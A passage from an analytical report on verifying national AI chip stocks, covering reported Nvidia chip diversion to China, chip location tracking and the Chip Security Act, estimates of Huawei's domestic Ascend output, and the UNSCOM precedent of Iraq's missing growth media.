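The Supermicro case has a similar gap between what sellers recorded and what investigators could trace. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers to China. They allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that most of them went to China, but the specific shipments they describe total at least $510 million, or about a fifth of the purchases. Prosecutors also allege that the scheme deceived inspectors. If so, even a physical spot check can give a false result. None of these allegations has been proved in court.

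### A serial number in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang contained restricted Nvidia equipment. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries the report, which makes it possible to follow the trace step by step:

1. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and offered a server rack as collateral. The lender's filing with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number.
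2. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database. The entry named Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model that holds 72 Blackwell chips.
3. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days after the report, it said it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

Gigabyte says it does not know how the rack got to Shanghai. It told reporters it had obtained the necessary export permits and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). It did not name the customer but said the customer was neither Megaspeed nor its Malaysian subsidiary. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

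The trace worked because someone had a serial number from Shanghai, which let Gigabyte quickly look up the first buyer. Gigabyte's records alone would have shown a lawful sale to Malaysia and no sign that the rack had moved. Another company at the same site had disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but not their serial numbers, which makes the servers harder to trace.

The 72 chips amount to about 180 H100-equivalents, or 0.03% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The site may hold many more. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million worth of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used as collateral, much of it listed at the site. The records leave out any equipment that nobody borrowed against.

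Malaysia, where the rack's known trail ended, could not have traced it alone. It did not have the sellers' records, and the sellers had no authority to search there. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of American AI chips since 2025, but the government says it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports. After the Gigabyte announcement, its trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. Singapore does not enforce unilateral US export controls, though it has charged four people and four companies with defrauding server suppliers by misrepresenting who would use the equipment.

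### What Nvidia says it knows

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2025, he said Nvidia had sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. He made a stronger claim about Megaspeed on 29 October 2026, telling Bloomberg, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one."

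Even if Nvidia counted every processor deployed at the sites it checked, another 50,000 could be missing because they were never at those sites. Checking for this would require comparing the count with the number of processors Megaspeed bought.

Two House committees questioned Huang in private on 1 December. He said he did not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In his prepared testimony, he stated that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

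Accounts differ on whether Huang withdrew his earlier denials. According to Eastland, Birnbaum and colleagues in *US lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO Huang of 'willful blindness' on China risks*, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted for the first time that chips had somehow got into China. The Foreign Affairs Committee said he refused to answer when asked whether he stood by his previous remarks. The committees had not released a transcript when CBS News published its account.

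Nvidia's sales ledgers should be much better evidence of how many chips it sold than its chief executive's memory, but they would not show whether Megaspeed kept the chips. At a public hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records about the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

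Verifiers also have reasons not to rely on a seller's assurances. Nvidia would lose business if it found that a large customer was smuggling. In October, it called the diversion that authorities and the media had found "insignificant" compared with the capacity China already has. But Epoch AI's 12 cases amount to about a quarter of the capacity that China bought lawfully or made itself, so "insignificant" would be fair only if most of those allegations were false.

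Dan Traficonte, who studies US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, gives the more charitable explanation that Nvidia could have done everything in its power and a customer could still have got away with it. Whether he is right matters little for a chip balance, because a seller that tried hard and missed the chips leaves the same gap as one that did not look.

### Getting chips to report their location

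Nvidia and Congress are both trying to track chips after the sale. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. It can indicate which country a chip is in, based partly on network delays.

In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require location-tracking software from Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Use was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and that the location data would be available for US government audits.

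The proposed Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal duty. The June 2026 text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and location signals. An earlier version, in ETO's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would also require licence holders to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to another user or been tampered with.

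All of these methods need something from the chip's operator:

| Method | What the operator has to do | What verifiers learn if the chip has gone |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Admit the auditors and show them the chips | That it is missing, but not where it went |
| Company statement | Tell the truth | Nothing, unless someone checks |
| Location signal | Connect the chip to a network and leave the mechanism intact | Its approximate location if it answers, otherwise nothing |
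| Fleet Intelligence | Install the software, keep it running and share the data | That it has stopped reporting |

Smugglers have no reason to install tracking software, and a chip that isn't reporting might be in China, broken or still in its box. The software's main benefit is that honest customers could show continuously which chips they still have. If Megaspeed had run it on every processor it imported, Nvidia would have known how many were reporting and from which countries, without waiting for a catalogue of Megaspeed's sites. Even if only some had run it, Nvidia would have known how many others to ask about.

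Nvidia's leverage to make buyers accept the software comes from future sales. A cloud company that needs new chips every year will probably accept it, but a shell company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear has little reason to keep its promises. Nvidia has also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of approved buyers, which may do more against shell companies than the software does.

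Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether legally required tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

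Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that location signals would be the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. The bill would locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

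In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March describes inspections as "periodic". Operators who know when inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The Commerce Department might be able to fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

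By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bill was not yet law. If it passes in December, the Commerce Department will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement. The bill appears not to cover chips already installed abroad unless someone moves them again, so it would do little about the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

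### Turning sales records into a limit

Sellers' records show how many chips were sold fairly well, but they are a poor guide to which country those chips are in now. Verifiers could avoid guessing a detection rate by confirming where lawful buyers' chips are and treating all others as possibly smuggled. Rough figures for the end of 2025 put the Nvidia chips held by owners other than large cloud and AI companies and lawful Chinese buyers at about 3 million H100-equivalents. If auditors could find only 63% of these, the share that Nvidia located at Megaspeed, about 1.1 million would remain unaccounted for. That would be a real upper limit on smuggled chips, somewhat below the top of Epoch AI's range, but the hidden stock could still be very large. If auditors found 95%, only 150,000 would remain, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median, and domestic output would become the largest uncertainty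 in China's balance.

The audits would need consent from cloud companies and governments in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, but not from China. The auditors would also have to confirm that the large companies still had their chips, but those chips have fewer owners and are kept at bigger sites.

### Who had a reason to hide

The number of chips smuggled under export controls is a poor guide to how many would be smuggled under an agreement, because the controls created much of the demand. After the United States began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips in China in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If an agreement let Chinese companies buy chips openly as long as they declared them, few would pay that much to a smuggler,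 but smuggling would continue under an agreement that still denied them chips.

A government seeking undeclared chips would still need smugglers, but it would probably be harder to catch than the companies in these cases. Chinese buyers were hiding their purchases from Washington and had little reason to hide them from Beijing. Shanghai Shuoyao's lender filed the serial number of a restricted rack with Chinese regulators, and Chinese customs recorded the $3.8 billion of imports that revealed the Malaysian gap. A state hiding chips from its treaty partners could keep its stock out of public filings and publish customs totals that matched its declaration. It also would not need dealers who advertise online, so the evidence behind the resale estimate would disappear.

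Outside the cheating state, verifiers could expect more help than American officials have had. Singapore does not enforce another country's export controls, but it would have to enforce an agreement it had signed. Malaysia could receive the buyer records it is now asking Nvidia for. A verification body could combine records from Nvidia, Gigabyte and every other server maker, and might notice a discrepancy like Megaspeed's within months. It would then know which company's chips were missing and could stop further sales, but it would still count the missing chips as possibly undeclared until somebody found them.

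## How many AI chips China can make on its own

Foreign sellers have no record of a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese cloud company installs, and the chip never crosses a border. Outsiders can still learn something from the parts and machines Chinese firms buy abroad, from the accounts of listed companies, and from taking finished chips apart.

Domestic output is growing fast. ChinaTalk estimated that all Chinese-designed AI chips produced through about the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 904,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will produce another 880,000 in 2026. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce, which matters for whether China can catch up, but the absolute number matters more for verification. Huawei's 2026 output would be about 15 times the capacity needed to complete a training run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days.

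### Estimates of Chinese output

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, even for past years. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, whereas SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends for the same year. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its stronger 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 1.5 million chips across all Ascend models.

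| Year | Source | Ascend chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Blablová and Rahman | 200,000 | 67,000 |
| 2024 | SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | At least 170,000 |
| 2025 | Blablová and Rahman (Huawei's reported target) | 400,000 | 130,000–310,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| 2026 | SemiAnalysis (without foreign memory) | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| 2026 | IEEE ComSoc (910C only) | 600,000 | 460,000 |
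| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Apart from Epoch AI's own total, the conversions use ChinaTalk's rates of about 0.34 H100-equivalents for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Each 910C contains two dies, so Bloomberg's figure of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026 means at most 800,000 910Cs. The lower estimate for 2024 excludes 910Cs, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because SemiAnalysis puts 910Bs alone at more than 250,000. Nobody outside China seems to have resolved that disagreement.

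Revenue gives a rough check on the 2026 estimates. In May, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If Huawei sold 800,000 chips in 2025, it earned about $9,400 on each, and it would need to sell 1.3 million at that average to earn $12 billion. Prices have since risen, with the new Ascend 950PR going from around 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 during the year, according to TrendForce (2026). If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026, its revenue must therefore be well above the May forecast.

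The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. This figure comes from *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), an account of a Reuters report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more by the end of December to reach Epoch AI's median. That is plausible, because Huawei planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for the second half of the year.

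Other Chinese designers sell many chips, though weaker ones. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba had sold an estimated 470,000, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. IDC's figures imply that companies other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped about 740,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. At the average rate for the smaller designers in ChinaTalk's count, those would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents in six months. This estimate is rough, since some of the chips may be AMD's and newer models are probably stronger than the average. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. All Chinese designers together may therefore make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year.

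### Plenty of dies, little memory

The scarcest input limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. SMIC's capacity to make their processor dies is uncertain. SemiAnalysis expected 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called its figures conservative. But Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025.

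The number of working dies on each wafer is harder still to know. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield implies 0.0026 defects per mm². At the same defect rate, the 665 mm² dies in a 910C would have a yield of about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in the newer Ascend 950 about 35%. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones, so it would produce roughly 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the Ascend 950. An outsider who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC ran for Huawei could still be wrong by a factor of three or more about the number of good dies. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yields at this level of technology are below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

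In 2025, though, it was possible to make a forecast for 2026 without resolving any of this, because memory was so much scarcer than dies. The calculation for the 910C goes like this:

1. If SMIC used all 60,000 of its monthly wafers for 910C dies and got 14 good ones from each, it would make about 10 million dies a year, enough for 5 million chips. SemiAnalysis also arrives at just over 5 million.
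2. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. A 910C needs eight, so that is enough for 250,000 chips.
3. Packaging probably allows more than this. Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI's model treats memory as the limit. If packaging turned out to be scarcer, the total would be lower still.
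4. The lowest number is 250,000 chips, or about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

Memory limits the estimated number of AI chips China can make, so any error in the memory estimate changes the total proportionally. SMIC's capacity could be a third of the assumed figure without changing the total.

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, based his forecast for 2026 on the same shortage. He expected China to acquire AI chips equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, so his median is roughly 810,000 H100-equivalents. He thought lawfully imported H200s would make up about 60% of that total and domestically produced Ascends about 25%, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends with dies illegally made abroad.

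### What happened to the forecast

Huawei passed that number by the middle of the year. Even if all 572,000 chips in IDC's count were the weaker 950s, the six-month total would be about 290,000 H100-equivalents. On Epoch AI's full-year estimate, Huawei's output alone would exceed Grunewald's median for all sources combined. In February, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) also cited a cautious estimate, which implied that Chinese plants would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 this year.

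Grunewald's forecast for imports is harder to judge. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia's chief executive said in the spring that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. If IDC is right and the chips were all H200s, they amounted to 678,000 H100-equivalents, already more than Grunewald expected for the year. If they were all H20s, they amounted to about 100,000.

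Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source shows where the extra Ascends came from:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not high-bandwidth | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign, from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

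SemiAnalysis forecast that China would make enough high-bandwidth memory for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 240,000. But Huawei got around the shortage by designing the 950PR to use slower memory that CXMT already made in large amounts. A shortage of one input limits production only of designs that need it, and a company under pressure can respond by changing the design. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C, so it is better suited to work such as reading a long prompt than to writing the answer. SemiAnalysis had mentioned slower memory as an option in 2025 but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models.

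It isn't certain that the 950PR works this way. Epoch AI infers it from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), however, describes a card built on the 950PR as carrying 112 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If that is right, Huawei has a source of such memory several times larger than Epoch AI's model contains.

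### Counting down a foreign stockpile

Foreign memory is the part of Huawei's supply that outsiders can best estimate, because Samsung and others recorded the exports. Epoch AI calculates the remaining stockpile with a small balance of its own:

1. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. That is 10.4 million.
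2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, Huawei used 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

The result depends heavily on the guess about Huawei's share. If the share were 70% instead of 80%, the remaining stacks would be enough for only 150,000 chips, and if it were 90%, they would be enough for 410,000. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because smuggled memory let Huawei save some of the stockpile in 2025. It estimates the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls this estimate highly speculative. SemiAnalysis says the distributors shipped the memory attached to non-functional chips, and believes this trade has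 since stopped.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, the number of Ascends with high-bandwidth memory will depend on smuggling and on CXMT, about which outsiders know much less. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 wafers a month for such memory only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Without these two delays, its estimate for 2026 would be four times as high, with enough Chinese memory for almost a million Ascends.

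Evidence from late in the year conflicts on whether CXMT could make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet do so. CXMT's latest version reportedly had yields of 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and CXMT's prospectus listed no project for such memory. Yet Huawei began deploying its 950DT chip, which needs this memory, on a large scale in August, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* cites a September Bloomberg report that the AI company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of the chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei says it designs the memory but does not say who makes it.

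CXMT might be further ahead than reporters think, or Huawei might have more smuggled memory than Epoch AI assumes. DeepSeek may also wait a long time for its chips. According to UDN, some customers who ordered 950DTs this autumn will not receive them until the second half of 2027, so a large order is weak evidence of large output.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Before SMIC could make enough dies, Huawei got them from TSMC through intermediaries, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying it. On paper, the customer was a Chinese company called Sophgo. Then someone took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that its die matched the ones TSMC was making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that TSMC maintained it had followed the rules, and that an investigation could lead to a fine of over $1 billion.

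TSMC's records listed the correct number of wafers but the wrong recipient, so a chip balance built from them would have shown zero for Huawei. An examiner who sorted the same records by chip design instead of by customer might have noticed that TSMC had made millions of large AI dies for a company with no comparable sales of finished chips.

Once the teardown had connected the design to Huawei, analysts could estimate the size of Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. Blablová and Rahman put it at over 2 million, and SemiAnalysis at more than 2.9 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so before any packaging losses the stock is enough for 770,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates differ by about 350,000 H100-equivalents, but the stock was finite, and in September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would use it up within about nine months.

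The Ascend 950 depends much more heavily on dies from SMIC, and no foreign foundry has a count of those. TSMC's records may still help with other parts of the system. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei still uses shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches and data-centre processors, which would free SMIC's wafers for Ascends.

### What toolmakers know about machines in China

Chinese plants rely heavily on foreign machines, so toolmakers have information about capacity that the plants' owners do not publish. If a toolmaker's engineers still service a machine and supply its spare parts, they learn whether it is running and roughly how heavily it is used. Service records could therefore be much better evidence than sales records, which only cover machines up to delivery. However, none of the estimates above uses service records, and controls that stopped foreign engineers from visiting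 a plant would also stop them from collecting this information.

Even if toolmakers' records listed every machine in a plant, they would be better for setting a ceiling on its output than for estimating how many AI chips it makes. ASML can lawfully sell an older scanner model, the NXT:1980, to some SMIC sites, and SemiAnalysis considers it capable of printing features as fine as those on Ascend chips. With older machines, SMIC has to use several exposures to print the finest patterns, so the number of wafers each machine can finish depends on the recipe.

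The limit on how many AI chips China can make on its own is already loosening. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It bought some of those machines to copy them, through a toolmaking company called SiCarrier that has raised $2.8 billion. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. SemiAnalysis also suspects that Chinese buyers may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment from its stated purpose. A toolmaker may therefore not know which plant has a machine it sold, or whether anyone has unpacked it.

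Toolmakers' accounts remain useful as an early warning. Huawei plans to raise the performance of its chips after 2030 by stacking processor dies, which requires bonding machines. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI. But EV Group, whose machines matter even more to Huawei's plan, is a private company that publishes no accounts. The Chinese firm Naura also unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. As Chinese plants replace Besi's machines with Naura's, Besi's sales to China will fall, and an outsider could easily misread that as a slowdown.

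### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

China has no extreme ultraviolet machines in commercial production. Epoch AI thinks domestic ones are unlikely before 2030 and expects SMIC to keep making chips of the 5-to-7-nanometre class until then. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats unconfirmed claims that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with it in 2026 and produce them in volume in 2027. Huawei's plan to prioritise stacking dies through 2031 suggests that it does not expect to have its own advanced machines next year.

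A working Chinese lithography machine would matter mainly because verifiers could no longer use ASML's register to rule out a secret advanced plant. It would have less effect on the number of undeclared chips over the next few years, because SMIC can already make more dies than Huawei has memory for, and a better machine would not supply the memory.

CSIS also warns that foreigners may learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late, because Beijing has good reasons to hide both strengths and weaknesses. If so, outside observers can at most be confident that China had no such machine in 2024 or 2025.

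### Few plants, unknown output

The argument for continuing to rely on estimates is that chip plants are enormous and few. In memory, CXMT has three plants running and is building more in Shanghai and Hefei. XMC, a smaller firm, has been working on a single line for high-bandwidth memory since 2024, but no production has been confirmed. The processor plants are SMIC's and two of unclear ownership that are dedicated to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that those two could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. A state that wanted secret chips would probably have to make them at one of perhaps a dozen known sites, and it could hardly hide the construction of another from satellites.

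But it is hard to estimate a plant's output from its location. CXMT's three plants can process about 300,000 wafers a month, and high-bandwidth memory will take up only about 30,000 of them at the end of 2026. If CXMT moved another tenth of its capacity to this memory, it would double the supply for AI chips, and the plants would look the same from above. The conversion requires special equipment, some of it foreign, so toolmakers might notice. For a chip like the 950PR, though, CXMT might not have to convert any capacity.

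As China's chip output grows, the same percentage error leaves room for more undeclared chips. With ChinaTalk's margin of error, the smallest hidden stock that accounting could reliably detect is about 60% of domestic output to date. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, so the detection threshold for that year's output would be about 600,000. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, and the threshold would be around 9 million. Lowering the threshold to a useful level would require counting wafers or chips inside the plants, with Beijing's permission.

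That scenario may never happen. It assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month, while some analysts expect 1.4 million, and Epoch AI describes the calculation as rough. Even at a tenth of the scenario's output, the threshold would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 15 training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days.

The clearest sign that foreign estimates of China's chip production have become unreliable would be a large number of finished chips that no known supply of parts can explain. Huawei's first-half shipments seemed to be such a case until Epoch AI traced them to slower memory and leftover stockpiles. If Huawei ships a million 950DTs in 2027 and still nobody can say where the memory came from, outsiders will no longer be able to estimate the maximum number of chips China can make.

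Teardowns will give another indication. The 910C contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and each foreign part gave analysts a supplier whose sales they could check. They can't do this for a chip with only Chinese parts, and they have even less to go on if the plant's machines are Chinese too. Outsiders would then depend on what Chinese companies choose to publish, which is currently quite a lot. CXMT listed its shares in July 2026, Moore Threads and MetaX report their quarterly revenue, and Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes. If each is a full system of 384 chips, those contain nearly 400,000 910Cs, or about 60% of the number SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. A government that was hiding chips could quickly stop such announcements.

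## Whether supplier knowledge makes declarations more believable

Nvidia and server makers keep records of the AI chips they sell, so if a state leaves some of those chips out of its declaration, another party may notice the shortfall and ask where they are. A state that wants to cheat therefore has to guess how much the other side knows, and the better it thinks the records are, the fewer chips it can expect to hide safely. The same records help an honest state by supporting its declaration with independent evidence.

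Suppose suppliers' records indicate, with 90% confidence, that the invented state holds between 420,000 and 480,000 chips. The table compares two declarations the state might make.

| Declaration | Compared with the records | Chips that could be missing | What the delegates can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430,000 | Inside the range | 0 to 50,000 | Accept it or look for better records |
| 350,000 | Below the range | 70,000 to 130,000 | Ask to see the missing chips, then request a challenge inspection |

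The declaration of 430,000 may be true, or it may leave out almost enough chips to repeat the training of Grok 4 in 100 days. The delegates have no grounds for a complaint either way. A declaration of 350,000 is much harder to explain innocently, and the delegates can object to it without knowing where the missing chips are. The gap would probably count as the "credible information" that MIRI's draft requires for a challenge inspection, but inspectors still wouldn't know which building to visit. If the sellers' records include delivery addresses, the delegates could start with the buyers whose chips do not appear at any declared site.

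### What a match, a gap or a refusal reveals

How much the delegates should trust a declaration that matches the records depends on how often a cheat's declaration would also match. Suppose 100 states make declarations and 20 of them are hiding chips. The delegates set their alarm so that 5% of honest states trigger it by chance, which is 4 of the 80 honest states. The alarm catches 95% of the cheats if the records are good but only 20% if they are rough, which is about the chance of detecting 50,000 hidden chips when the standard error is 60,000.

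| Records | Cheats among states with a gap | Cheats among states without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 19 of 23 (83%) | 1 of 77 (1%) |
| Rough | 4 of 8 (50%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |

Before comparing declarations with supplier records, the delegates thought any given state had a 20% chance of cheating. If a state's declaration matches, rough records lower this only to 17%, which does little for an honest state's reputation. Good records lower it to 1%. However, a state that knows the records are good will probably hide fewer chips, and a smaller hidden stock is less likely to produce a mismatch. The 1% therefore applies only to stocks large enough for the records to detect.

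Refusing an inspection is also stronger evidence of cheating when supplier records don't match the state's declaration. Without any supplier records, an honest state has little to gain from letting foreigners into its military sites. Suppose 20 of 100 states are cheating, and 60% of honest states and 90% of cheats would refuse. Then 48 honest states and 18 cheats refuse, so the chance that a refusing state is cheating is 27%, only slightly higher than the 20% before the request.

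An honest state with an apparent gap of 80,000 chips has a strong reason to let inspectors in, because it can clear its name by showing them the chips. Suppose only 20% of such honest states would refuse, while cheats still refuse 90% of the time. With good records, about 17 cheats and one honest state refuse, so a state that refuses has roughly a 95% chance of cheating. Most of that suspicion comes from the gap, which had already raised the chance to 83% before the refusal.

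The refusal rates are invented, and there is little experience to base better ones on, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rates also depend on refusals being clear, but a government could agree to the visit and then spend three weeks arguing about which rooms are off limits.

### Iraq's bacterial growth media

The closest precedent for using import records to catch a false declaration comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find them and supervise their destruction. Iraq denied that it had ever had a biological weapons programme and admitted only to basic research by ten people, who had written ten papers.

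Growth media are nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while a germ-weapons plant needs tonnes. In its April report, UNSCOM (1995) compared Iraq's imports with what it could find:

39 tonnes imported in 1988 − 22 tonnes still in storage = 17 tonnes missing

Iraq admitted importing the growth media but said that it was for hospitals and that someone had ordered too much by mistake. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 purchases would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

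Other details of the orders made the explanation unlikely. Hospitals normally receive media in packages of up to a kilogram, because it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They did not include the types that hospitals use most. The health ministry also kept buying media in small amounts through its own import office, once ordering a few kilograms of two types only months after the other import office had bought 2¼ tonnes of them.

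Iraq said that the missing 17 tonnes of media had gone to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. It also said that none had gone to regions without riots, such as the Baghdad region. Iraq produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the media, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

The dispute unfolded over about a year:

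1. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed its evidence and tried to draw up a balance of the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).
2. In March 1995, Iraq submitted a new declaration that repeated its denial.
3. In April, UNSCOM reported the missing 17 tonnes to the Security Council. It concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the media at least partly to make biological weapons.
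4. In late May, Iraq refused to discuss the matter with UNSCOM's experts. Other governments were meanwhile giving UNSCOM further documents that supported its conclusion, according to the June edition of UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).
5. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents in large quantities, but denied putting them into weapons.
6. On 4 August, it repeated this in writing.
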